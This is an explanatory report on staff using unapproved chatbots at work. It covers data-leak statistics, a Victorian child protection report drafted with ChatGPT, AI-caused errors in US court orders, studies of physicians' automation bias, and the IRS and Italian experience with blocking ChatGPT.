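| Lost device or papers | 419 | 1% |
| Wrong access settings | 344 | 1% |

Chatbot uploads most likely fall under "Other". If so, there were at most 4,074, and probably far fewer, since the category must cover many other mishaps. Surveys suggest a much larger problem. In PagerDuty's poll of office staff, 34% said they had put customer data into a public AI tool. If only one in a hundred of the nearly ten million people in work in the Netherlands had done this in 2025, there would have been almost 100,000 cases.

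Some of the gap may reflect that survey's weaknesses, but employers can also report only the leaks they know about. A person who opens a misaddressed letter often tells the office that sent it, but a patient has no way of knowing that a receptionist has pasted their history into a chatbot.

Financial firms, public bodies, and health and welfare organisations together reported about three-quarters of the Dutch breaches. They hold a lot of personal data and send many letters, and the regulator allows bulk reports, which mostly concern misdirected post, so their large share doesn't show that they are careless.

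In its chapter on AI, the regulator writes about criminals rather than employees. It warns that criminals can use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Recorded attacks that took over accounts rose from 607 in 2024 to 1,742 in 2025. The regulator blames almost all of these on phishing but does not say how many involved AI.

### Armed forces

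According to the Dutch defence ministry, its internal privacy supervisor received about 210 reports of possible data leaks in 2025, compared with 213 in 2024 and 285 in 2023. The ministry passed 27 of the 2025 cases on to the national regulator.

The supervisor says the typical reports involve hacks, misdirected data, lost or stolen devices, leaks at suppliers, and shared folders that too many people could open, some of which held criminal records and other sensitive data. Medical data regularly went to the wrong doctor or patient. The supervisor does not list chatbots among the typical causes, but warns that staff who know too little about AI could unknowingly let classified information end up in AI models. The ministry offered AI courses in 2025 but had no central plan for them.

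The warning describes something that could happen, not an incident. It would be hard to tell from these reports whether it had happened. Staff file the reports themselves, and the supervisor found that the quality and completeness of the new central register needed more attention. The reports also concern personal data, so a unit that found a secret supply plan in someone's ChatGPT history would handle it mainly as a security matter, through channels that publish little. The public Pentagon investigations, including the one into Pete Hegseth's messages about planned strikes, mostly concern messaging apps.

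### Companies and banks

The first corporate leak to draw wide attention came in spring 2023, when Korean media reported that Samsung engineers had pasted source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it. Samsung then banned generative AI tools on company devices.

Banks have less reason than government agencies to publish this kind of leak. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. An employee who pastes a few clients' files into a chatbot would seldom affect a bank's share price, so the bank might never tell investors, even if it takes the leak seriously. It may still have to notify the affected customers or its regulators, but those notices do not always become public. Company filings will therefore tend to show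 only the larger leaks, or those that a bank chose to disclose.

### IBM's breach figures

Vendors and journalists often cite two figures from IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, both easy to misread. The report found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach involving unsanctioned AI, and that a high level of unsanctioned AI added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study for IBM. It interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025, so the one-in-five figure applies only to organisations that had a breach. If, to take an invented figure, one organisation in ten had a breach of this kind in a given year, and IBM's sample were typical of them, unsanctioned AI would have played a part in breaches at 2% of all organisations.

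IBM also defines "breach" broadly, as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, whether or not anyone is known to have read them. That definition covers the Australian spreadsheet and would also cover a database that criminals had copied and sold, although the dangers to the victims are very different. A breach "involving" unsanctioned AI could also start with an attack on an AI tool that staff had connected to company systems without approval, rather than with someone pasting text into ChatGPT. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often pasted text leads to a breach.

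The $670,000 is the difference between the average breach cost at organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI and the average at those with little or none. It is about 15% of the study's overall average of $4.44 million. The researchers asked people at each organisation to estimate the costs of detecting the breach, notifying those affected, responding afterwards and losing business, rather than taking the figures from company accounts. Respondents also had to judge how much unsanctioned AI their organisation had, which the surveys of staff show is hard to know.

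Even if the estimates are sound, unsanctioned AI may not have caused the extra $670,000 in costs. An organisation that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also not know where it keeps its customer data or who can open it, and those weaknesses would make any breach slower to contain and more expensive. A hospital therefore could not use the figure to work out what it would save by stopping its staff from using ChatGPT. Comparing organisations of the same size and industry, with similar security, would help to separate the effect of unsanctioned AI from that of weak security. IBM sells security and AI-governance products, so it benefits when customers believe that leaving unsanctioned AI alone would cost them $670,000.

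## How unchecked chatbot text enters official records and decisions

Unsanctioned chatbot use can also cause harm without leaking confidential text. An employee can copy a wrong answer into a report, a medical note or a court order, and other people can act on it without knowing that it came from a chatbot. Approved tools can produce the same errors, but an employee who secretly uses a personal account is less likely to ask a colleague to check the result, and the employer cannot look up what the employee typed.

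### How a draft becomes a record

The prompt is usually much shorter than the document requested. A caseworker might type six bullet points from a home visit and ask for a page of professional prose. The chatbot has no other information about the visit, so it has to pad the six points or add to them. Some of the additions may be hallucinations, which are fluent but false AI-generated statements.

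A chatbot can also change the judgement in a document without inventing any facts. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), guidance from OVIC, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, describes a hypothetical teacher who generates an email about a pupil, dislikes the tone and tries again. The second version changes the opinion of the child as well as the tone, and the teacher sends it to the parents.

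The caseworker then reads the draft. Checking every sentence against the notes might take as long as writing the page, so a busy caseworker will be tempted to skim for obvious mistakes. A manager reads a document that looks finished and signs it, normally relying on the caseworker for the facts. The text is then filed under an official's name, and a judge or the next caseworker reads it as something that official saw and thought about.

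A careful reviewer can still stop a bad draft. In another of OVIC's scenarios, an employee has a chatbot write a parole report, including the risk assessment, and relies on it to recommend that the prisoner stay in prison. The supervisor notices the flawed reasoning and redoes the analysis, whereas the manager in the real case that OVIC investigated signed the employee's report.

### A doll in a child protection report

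OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened in one government department. A young child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing judged the child to be at unacceptable risk, and the Children's Court removed the child from the parents under interim orders. In or around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report in support of a longer-term order. The report covered the risks to the child and the parents' ability to keep the child safe. The team manager reviewed it and signed it off.

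One passage of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but a later one listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also described sexually violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct". Some sentences made no sense, and some words had American spellings.

The doll existed and the parents had supplied it, so ChatGPT could make the error about it without inventing anything. Today's models are much better than those of 2023, and one might well have noticed the contradiction, but only if the worker had told it about the father. If the worker wrote each part of the report from separate notes, the prompt for the passage on toys may have mentioned only the toys. Neither the department nor OVIC could check this, because they could not see the prompts.

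About a week after the worker's report went to the court, a lawyer for the department read it on the day of another hearing. The lawyer found the language odd, doubted the risk assessment and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement and notified the people whose information was in the original. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision by the department or the court. The department acknowledged that the errors could have led it to intervene too weakly to protect the child.

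The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn dot points into professional-looking paragraphs, but claimed to have removed names first and checked the results. OVIC did not accept this. Names appeared often in the suspect passages, and colleagues described the worker demonstrating ChatGPT with clients' names. OVIC also doubted that someone in a hurry would take out every identifying detail and then put it all back. It made its finding on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it considered the finding more likely than not to be true. The worker had resigned, which limited how much the department could ask.

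The worker may not have broken a clear rule. The department had no policy on chatbots until it published its first guidance on 25 October 2023, probably after the worker had written the report. The department argued that the worker had breached its general policy on acceptable use of technology, and its secretary, Peta McCannon, later described the use as unauthorised. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general policies whether or how they could use ChatGPT. The use was unsanctioned because nobody had approved the tool, although the worker had not been told to avoid it.

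### How far it had spread

The worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer. The department therefore reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year. In 100 of them, it found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT for court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments.

The signs were mostly stylistic, such as extravagant praise for parents or unusual legal terms. The senior staff reviewing the documents sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice. The figure of 100 therefore counts suspected uses of ChatGPT. It may include documents that people wrote badly by themselves, and it will have missed any chatbot text that somebody edited well.

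One of the suspect passages described a filthy family home in great detail, including empty pizza boxes and mildew in the bathrooms. These details are useful evidence of neglect if a caseworker saw them, but invented evidence against the family if the caseworker typed "house very messy" and ChatGPT supplied the rest. Someone reading the file years later cannot tell which happened. Errors can also favour the parents, as in the doll passage, which made them look better than they were.

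The department concluded that none of the other suspected cases could have affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the doll case. OVIC agreed after reading nine examples that the department had chosen.

The department also found in its usage logs for July to December 2023 that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. The logs could not show what staff typed or count anyone who used a private phone. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed these employees to ask for examples of safe and constructive use. Ten replied, with examples that included translation, study and writing documents.

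### The order and what followed

In September 2024 OVIC's deputy commissioner, Rachel Dixon, served the department with a compliance notice, which it is a criminal offence to disobey. The department had to tell child protection staff not to use chatbots such as ChatGPT in their official duties. By 5 November 2024 it also had to block 15 named tools for those staff and begin looking regularly for similar ones to block. The notice covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, a business product, as well as free websites, so OVIC was concerned about both wrong text in children's files and where the data went. The department could apply to relax the notice if the tools or its own safeguards improved.

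McCannon accepted that the department had broken the state's privacy rules on accuracy and security, but she called the case an isolated incident and wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC pointed out that it had, since a report to the Children's Court is sensitive work. The 100 suspected cases also cast doubt on her claim that the incident was isolated, though nobody can prove how many involved ChatGPT.

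As issued, the notice required the department to keep the block in place until 5 November 2026. In its 2026 written answers to a parliamentary committee (*Question on notice*), OVIC disclosed that other organisations had since reported staff entering personal information into public chatbots, but it did not say how many. According to a government-wide reply to OVIC from April 2024, which the answers also describe, public bodies generally knew about their formal AI projects but knew much less about what individual employees were doing.

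In OVIC's 2024 round of data security reports, 48% of Victorian public organisations answered that they were not using generative AI, while 20% were using it and 26% planned to. The 48% is hard to interpret because some of those organisations probably had staff who used ChatGPT without telling anyone. OVIC planned to repeat the questions in 2026.

OVIC also revised its guidance in June 2026 to address decisions more clearly. Under the revised guidance, public bodies should not use publicly available chatbots to make decisions, carry out assessments or do other administrative work that may have consequences for individuals. As written, this applies even if the employee types nothing confidential.

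### Two faulty court orders

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false information after the parties pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*. Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges whether AI was involved. Both replied that their staff had used it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee published their letters.

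Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued his faulty opinion in June, attributing invented quotations to defendants. He explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. In a passage quoted by Fox News, Neals wrote that his chambers prohibited generative AI in research and drafting, and that he had told staff, including interns, about this rule verbally. If the intern had heard the rule, the use was unsanctioned. Neals has since put the rule in writing.

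Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes a judge as banning AI after an error, but he says he only put an existing ban in writing.

Henry Wingate issued the other ruling in Mississippi on 20 July. MeriTalk reported that his order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service that links to its sources, to compile public information from the docket, the court's list of filings in the case. The parts of Wingate's letter quoted by Fox News do not mention any rule against this, so there is no good reason to call it unsanctioned. The clerk was summarising public documents, so confidentiality was not the problem either.

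Wingate wrote that the order was an early draft that "had not gone through the standard review process", according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025). A second law clerk must now check every draft independently before it reaches him. That is a sensible precaution, although the existing review might have caught the order's mention of people who were not in the case if the draft had gone through it.

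Courts are unusually good at finding chatbot errors because opposing sides check each ruling against the case documents. A parent in a child protection case may not have a lawyer with time to do the same, and patients seldom read their doctors' notes that closely.

### An immigration agent's account of using force

In November 2025 the federal judge Sara Ellis issued a 223-page opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* on how immigration agents had treated protesters and journalists in the Chicago area. In a two-sentence footnote, she described an agent, seen on body-camera video, asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from several images and a brief sentence about an encounter (Above the Law). In her view the practice makes the agents less credible and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Fortune, 2025).

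A use-of-force report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why the agent used force. The one sentence and few still images given to ChatGPT could not establish the order of events, whether anyone gave a warning or how long people had to obey it, yet a convincing narrative needs all of these.

Ellis found errors of this kind in the agents' reports. One agent wrote that he had waited "a considerable amount of time" before using tear gas, but the video shows him rolling the canister towards protesters without giving them a chance to comply, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago*. This does not show that ChatGPT wrote the report, since people also write false reports without it. Ellis raised ChatGPT as a possible explanation, supported by at least one confirmed instance of its use.

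Fox 32 Chicago identifies the user as an agent of Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The department had been blocking ChatGPT for most employees that summer, so the use was probably unsanctioned, though that depends on which account the agent used and whether the agent had an exception. According to a summary in Minnesota Lawyer (2025), agencies lack clear policies on AI in law enforcement reports, which would make it harder to say what the agent was allowed to do.

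### Why reviewers miss the errors

Researchers were studying automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, long before chatbots. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, drew on aviation, medicine and the armed forces. It separated complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely, from bias, in which they adopt its advice without independently checking it. The review attributed both to how people divide their limited attention. Chatbots may make automation bias worse because their fluent explanations make their answers more believable.

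*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* presents this last point as a reason to worry. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* directly tests how wrong advice affects physicians.

All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive error-free suggestions and the others to receive suggestions with serious mistakes planted in them. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

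In a trial where all the physicians had access to ChatGPT, those offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis. The trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it did not measure the harm done by using AI, although the healthcare newsletter by Patel that reports these figures presents them that way. Good advice may have raised the first group's scores above what its members would have managed alone, in which case the damage from bad advice would be smaller than 14 points. But about 30% of the physicians did not consult ChatGPT. If the advice affected only those who did, the gap among them was about 20 points.

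Every group in the trial took the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. The researchers also planted the errors, so the result does not measure how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes on its own.

Giving sources does not solve the problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a research assistant that looks up medical texts and cites them, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Much depended on whether a physician thought at least one citation backed up CORA's answer:

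| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, physician at first wrong: share who switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, physician at first right: share who kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers in the bottom row are small. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible to begin with. The result still matters for services such as OpenEvidence, the medical tool that most AI users preferred at the American hospital described earlier, and Perplexity, which Wingate's clerk used. Both show their sources, and a hurried reader may treat a link as proof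 that somebody has checked the answer.

These physicians had at least committed to their own answer before they saw the machine's, but an employee who asks ChatGPT for a first draft has nothing to compare it with.

AI advice still helps doctors on average. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of the trials, reports that clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varies and many of the studies are at risk of bias. In one early trial, access to GPT-4 brought no significant improvement in diagnosis. In another, it improved doctors' decisions about patient care, but they took longer. An employer who wants fewer errors therefore has reason to worry mainly about wrong answers that go unnoticed, which are harder to catch when the tool is unapproved. Caseworkers may find them harder to catch than doctors do, because a judgement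 about a parent, unlike many diagnoses, may never be shown to be right or wrong.

Neither the 44-physician trial nor Chanda and colleagues' study involved real patients, so they measured wrong answers rather than injuries. To show that an unapproved chatbot had hurt someone, an investigator would have to connect the injury to a chat on a doctor's private account. A bank would have the same difficulty with a trading loss, because its systems record who placed an order, when and at what price, but not what the trader had read on a phone beforehand. Counts of both kinds of harm would therefore tend to be too low.

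### Prompts that stay in a private account

In Victoria, the worker's prompts would probably have settled the main dispute quickly, by showing whether the worker entered names and whether they told ChatGPT what the father had done with the doll. But only the worker could open the chat history. The department had to infer what had happened from American spellings and a contradiction about the doll, and it could not do so confidently for the other 100 cases.

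Victorian public bodies also have legal duties to keep records, which OVIC says still apply when staff use public chatbots. If the prompts and drafts stay on a personal account, the agency holds only the finished document. This affects people who use freedom-of-information law to see their files. In 2024–25 OVIC accepted 57 requests to review agencies' decisions about personal health records, 54 about police records and 17 about prisoners' records. A person who obtains a report this way can see what an official signed, but not whether the official wrote it or what facts the prompt left out.

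The agency cannot produce the chat when a court asks for it, and it cannot destroy the text either. Victorian privacy law requires public bodies to destroy personal information they no longer need, but OVIC warns that the chatbot company may keep it indefinitely.

Medical notes lose similar information. Suppose a doctor asks ChatGPT about a patient with chest pain, forgets to mention a recent long flight, and accepts a reassuring answer. The flight matters because sitting still for hours can cause a blood clot that travels to the lungs. The next doctor sees the conclusion in the notes with no sign that it came from a chatbot or that the question was incomplete. If the patient later becomes seriously ill, the hospital's reviewers will look for an error in the doctor's reasoning and may never learn about the prompt.

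Auditors normally check a figure by tracing it back to the document it came from. If an employee used a personal chatbot account to summarise 40 invoices, the auditor can recheck the invoices but cannot see which ones the employee pasted in or whether the chatbot left one out. US brokers may also be unable to produce a record of such an exchange for a regulator.

Employers have therefore had to find out in other ways. In Victoria, a lawyer noticed strange language, opposing parties found the errors in the two court orders, and the immigration agent happened to be wearing a camera. A well-written report with one wrong detail, about a family without a lawyer, would probably have gone unnoticed.

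## What bans and network blocks achieve

An employer that cannot see what staff type into private chatbot accounts can ban chatbots in writing and try to enforce the ban with a network block. The most detailed public figures on such a block come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

### From an email to a blocked website

On 16 June 2023 the chief information officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told its bureaus by email that staff should not send ChatGPT or similar public tools any query that "might reveal sensitive or other non-public information" about the department's work. The IRS told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits it, that it had responded by blocking AI websites and disabling AI features in software it already used. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) puts the number of blocked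 sites at 39.

A block of this kind relies on a list of web addresses. When an employee on the IRS network tries to open a listed site, network equipment refuses the connection, shows a message that access is denied and logs the attempt. Employees can still open any AI site that isn't on the list.

The block therefore did not match the email. It kept employees from using ChatGPT even for tasks the email allowed, such as explaining a spreadsheet formula, and it would not have stopped them from pasting a taxpayer's file into a chatbot missing from the list, which the email prohibited.

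Security staff also have to keep the blocklist up to date. For each new chatbot, they must learn that it exists, decide that employees should not use it, and write a rule to block it.

### What the IRS logs recorded

TIGTA examined the network logs for 91 days, from 31 October 2023 to 29 January 2024, and confirmed that the existing rules worked. It also found gaps:

| What the logs showed | Count | What the count leaves open |
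|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts to open ChatGPT | 531 | How many people tried, and whether they then used a phone |
| Successful visits to another AI site | 191 | Who visited, and what they typed, if anything |
| Employees found to have got round the block | 1 | How many others did so unnoticed |

The 191 visits were possible because nobody had written the rule to block the site, although the IRS security centre had already identified it as one that employees should not visit. After the inspectors asked about that gap and the one the single employee had used, the centre closed both. TIGTA recommended that the IRS keep searching its logs for AI sites and blocking them. The IRS agreed, and TIGTA lists the recommendation as open.

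The 531 attempts were about six a day. Even if each came from a different person, that would be less than 1% of the agency's more than 80,000 staff. In the Australian child protection department described earlier, which had no block at the time, almost 13% of staff opened ChatGPT on work devices in six months. The IRS figure looks low in comparison, but someone who has seen the refusal message once has little reason to try again. The logs would show few attempts whether the block had persuaded staff to give up chatbots or moved them all to their phones.

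Some attempts may have been accidental, such as a click on a link in a news story, and one persistent employee could account for dozens of attempts. The published figures don't cover the months before the block, so they don't measure how much the block reduced use, even on work computers.

The 531 refusals and 191 visits concern different websites, so they can't be combined to estimate how often the block failed. The counts also differ because a person who gets into a site may return every day, while a person who is refused usually stops. TIGTA gave no count for the other blocked sites.

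### TikTok on investigators' phones

The IRS had already struggled to enforce a simpler ban. In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from government devices, and in February 2023 the White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to remove it. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023) found that in August, about five months after the deadline, IRS criminal investigators could still open TikTok's website on more than 2,800 phones. About 900 investigators could also open it on their computers.

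The rest of the IRS had blocked TikTok, but the investigators' division managed its devices separately, with software from a different vendor. Investigators may have good reasons to look at a suspect's videos, and the law allows exceptions for law enforcement if a senior official approves and documents them. The division had not requested an exception and told the inspectors it would not seek one for the 900 employees, because outside software kept their computers from connecting to TikTok directly, FedScoop reported. The IRS refused to block TikTok on the 2,800 phones and instead set up a process for deciding on exceptions. TIGTA counted the devices that could open TikTok, so it is unknown how many investigators opened it.

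Phones were a weak point elsewhere in the agency too. The Treasury had listed 26 websites and apps linked to TikTok's parent company. When the inspectors tested them in June 2023, IRS computers blocked all but one, a video game's website, while IRS phones blocked only five. The inspectors could find no current website or app for nine of the 26, so perhaps a dozen were actually open on phones. The agency began blocking the rest as soon as the inspectors reported the gap.

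About 770 people also used their own phones for IRS work under an official scheme. The budget office told TIGTA that the TikTok ban applied to these phones. IRS officials replied that they could not dictate what people do on their own devices without violating the owners' constitutional rights, though they later agreed to review the scheme's rules. A chatbot ban would raise the same dispute over phones in the scheme, and the IRS has no list of the private phones that other employees bring to work.

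The IRS has had more success blocking webmail. TIGTA (2025) found that the IRS was blocking more than 1,000 email websites and effectively preventing staff from using them to send out taxpayer data. That list is much longer than the list of AI sites but probably easier to maintain, because webmail services change slowly. Staff also lose little when they can't open private email at work, because the IRS gives them a work account, whereas in 2023 most of them had no such substitute for ChatGPT.

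### What the Treasury allows now

On 30 October 2023, before the IRS logs started, a presidential order discouraged agencies from imposing "broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. It directed them instead to restrict particular services after assessing the risks, and to give staff secure alternatives. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration has pushed agencies even harder to adopt AI.

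The IRS bought 150 ChatGPT Enterprise licences for use within the Treasury in autumn 2024, according to FedScoop. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude for all three branches of government. A 27-month agreement with OpenAI, at half price, was due to start in October 2026 (GSA).

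By February 2026 the Treasury had a department-wide version of ChatGPT. Staff may use it to summarise and analyse "all but the highest sensitivity data sets", according to the department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). IRS auditors can now use generative AI to draft document requests and audit reports, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.

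The rule on consumer chatbots became stricter over the same period. The 2023 email had told staff not to reveal sensitive or non-public information. In the manual section issued on 10 February 2026, the IRS (2026) forbids staff to use any AI system that it or the Treasury has not approved. It warns that even "seemingly innocuous work-related matters" can reveal the agency's plans if outsiders combine them. Staff who break the rules can lose their jobs.

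An IRS employee who pastes a published press release into free ChatGPT breaks a rule, because the IRS allows only the tools on its approved list. An Interior Department employee may paste it, because Interior's policy limits where each kind of data may travel, which it calls a "trust boundary", and public information may go anywhere. Interior's staff therefore have to classify each piece of text correctly before they paste it, while IRS staff only have to know which tools are approved.

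The Coast Guard also tolerated commercial chatbots at first, then banned them once it had alternatives to offer. Staff accept a ban on a single product more easily because they can switch to a similar one. For instance, the Australian infrastructure operators that blocked DeepSeek left their staff with a choice of other chatbots.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. The nationwide block gave researchers a rare chance to compare people who had lost access with people who had not.

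*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban and the four after it. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. The result is the effect of the ban, provided that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

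The ban had no significant effect on the programmers' overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. More experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems in their code, but that result is only weakly significant. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing down beginners who could not spot them. They measured experience by the age of each programmer's GitHub account, which is only a rough guide.

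An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two days and then recovered. The figure covered only releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish, and only users who had listed an employer or other organisation. About 2% of these users published a release on a given day, so the 50% drop came from a small number of events. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The 2024 version, which had more than four times as many users, replaced this result.

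*Beyond Code* (2025) tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal weekly before, during and after the ban, and found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. Its result may differ from Kreitmeir and Raschky's because it covers a longer period, since people who lose a tool for four days can postpone the work they would have used it for.

Many Italians also looked for a way round the ban. In the first working week, Google searches for tools that can bypass such blocks rose in Italy compared with other EU countries, by 52 percentage points on the first day and 21 on average. The number of people using one such tool rose by about 9%, while use of a closely related one hardly changed. These tools have other uses, and the researchers could not see who used them to open ChatGPT.

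Both research teams found that Italy's ban had some effect on programmers' work, so at least some people probably lost access or lost time. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid bypass tools on work devices and networks, so people may have used them mainly on their own devices at home. An employer's block could have the same effect on a smaller scale, but staff can get past it more easily than Italians could get past the national ban, because they need only a phone.

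### The case for a ban

A ban makes most sense where a disclosure would do serious harm and could not be undone. An employer cannot recall a file from a private account the way it can correct a faulty report. A year after a worker uploaded the details of Australian flood victims to ChatGPT, the agency involved still listed the exposure as ongoing. Monitoring may detect such disclosures too late. At CISA, where the acting director had an exemption from the department's block, sensors raised alerts about his uploads but did not prevent them.

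Employers also cannot read everything their staff type. The Treasury Department forwards every prompt and conversation from its own ChatGPT, along with the names of uploaded files, to its security centre. The centre could search them for tax numbers, but its staff could hardly read them all, and the text has already left the employee's computer by the time it arrives. The department would receive nothing from a personal account, so to prevent a leak there, it has to stop the employee from opening the site.

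A total ban is also easy to remember. If the rule depends on the data, each employee has to judge whether a paragraph is sensitive, and busy people will sometimes get it wrong. Someone who asks an innocent question about one tax case also cannot know what twenty colleagues have asked about the same company, and the questions together may be sensitive. Consequences for other people can also justify a block. The Victorian regulator ordered one after a chatbot-drafted report was wrong about the danger to a child.

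Blocking ChatGPT on the ordinary office network mostly protects personal data and controlled unclassified information, because staff already cannot open it from classified networks. The block therefore adds little protection for classified information. That information seems to be the strongest reason for a block, since a single leaked plan could get people killed and no amount of time saved would make up for it.

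Even a block that staff can get round may make leaks smaller. An employee can type a question about a case into a phone in a minute, but would not retype a spreadsheet of 12,000 rows. If the employer also blocks private email, as the IRS does, moving a large file to a personal device takes effort and planning. That might have deterred the worker who uploaded the flood victims' details. Even if a block moved every user to a phone, it could still prevent the worst leaks, though nobody seems to have measured whether blocks reduce the amount of text staff share.

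Supporters of bans often cite Samsung's 2023 leak of source code and meeting notes. The company discovered the leak after lifting an initial ban on ChatGPT, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). This order of events suggests that the ban had been preventing such uploads. But engineers may have made similar uploads during the ban from their own devices, where Samsung could not see them.

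A weaker argument in the same paper involves Amazon, where a company lawyer warned staff not to share code with ChatGPT after the company had reportedly seen answers that reproduced its internal data. But ChatGPT had at that time been trained mainly on text collected up to 2021, a year before its public release. The resemblance therefore probably had another cause, such as similar code on public websites.

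An effective ban would also make some staff less productive. If the 6.4% estimate from Italy applied to an agency's programmers, they would lose about one working day of output in sixteen. The loss would be greater for staff who rely on a chatbot to work around a disability, such as the blind software professionals who told interviewers about using AI in secret.

### Whether bans push use out of sight

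Critics often argue that bans push chatbot use out of sight. There is decent evidence that some staff carry on where the employer cannot see them, even without the surveys by companies that sell security products. There is very little evidence for the stronger reading, that so many carry on that the ban achieves nothing or makes matters worse.

The most direct evidence comes from *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, the interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Three participants said they kept AI off their work devices and used it on personal laptops, one of them to "save myself". Another, whose employer allowed AI, said they would "happily use it under the radar" if it were not allowed. Such choices would keep AI use out of a company's logs. But three people are too few to show how common this is, and the interviewees had stronger reasons than most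 to keep using AI.

Larger-scale evidence comes from country-wide restrictions. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied scientists in places where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, such as China and Russia. They trained a program to recognise the chatbot's style in the summaries of scientific papers. At the time, that style included unusually frequent use of words like "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6% of new papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and the rate was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access.

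More than 80% of the papers from the restricted countries came from China, where scientists have an obvious reason to use a chatbot to polish their English. Without the restrictions, use might have been even higher. The researchers tried to account for the language difference by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where ChatGPT was unavailable. They also checked that the gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot opened to the public.

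The study shows that many determined professionals get round a restriction. It is a poor guide to how office workers would respond to an employer's ban, because most of these scientists were not risking their jobs. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that bans rarely end a practice but may make it enough trouble to put off casual users. Many office workers are probably casual users.

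The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found a higher rate of rule-breaking under bans, but this does not show that bans increase rule-breaking overall, because the rate leaves out everyone who stopped using AI.

People were also hiding their chatbot use before most employers had a policy. In a February 2023 survey by the workplace app Fishbowl, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, 70% of those who used ChatGPT for work said they had not told their employers. Fishbowl's users are not typical staff, and many may have seen no need to mention it. Still, some of the hidden use that employers blame on a ban would have been hidden anyway.

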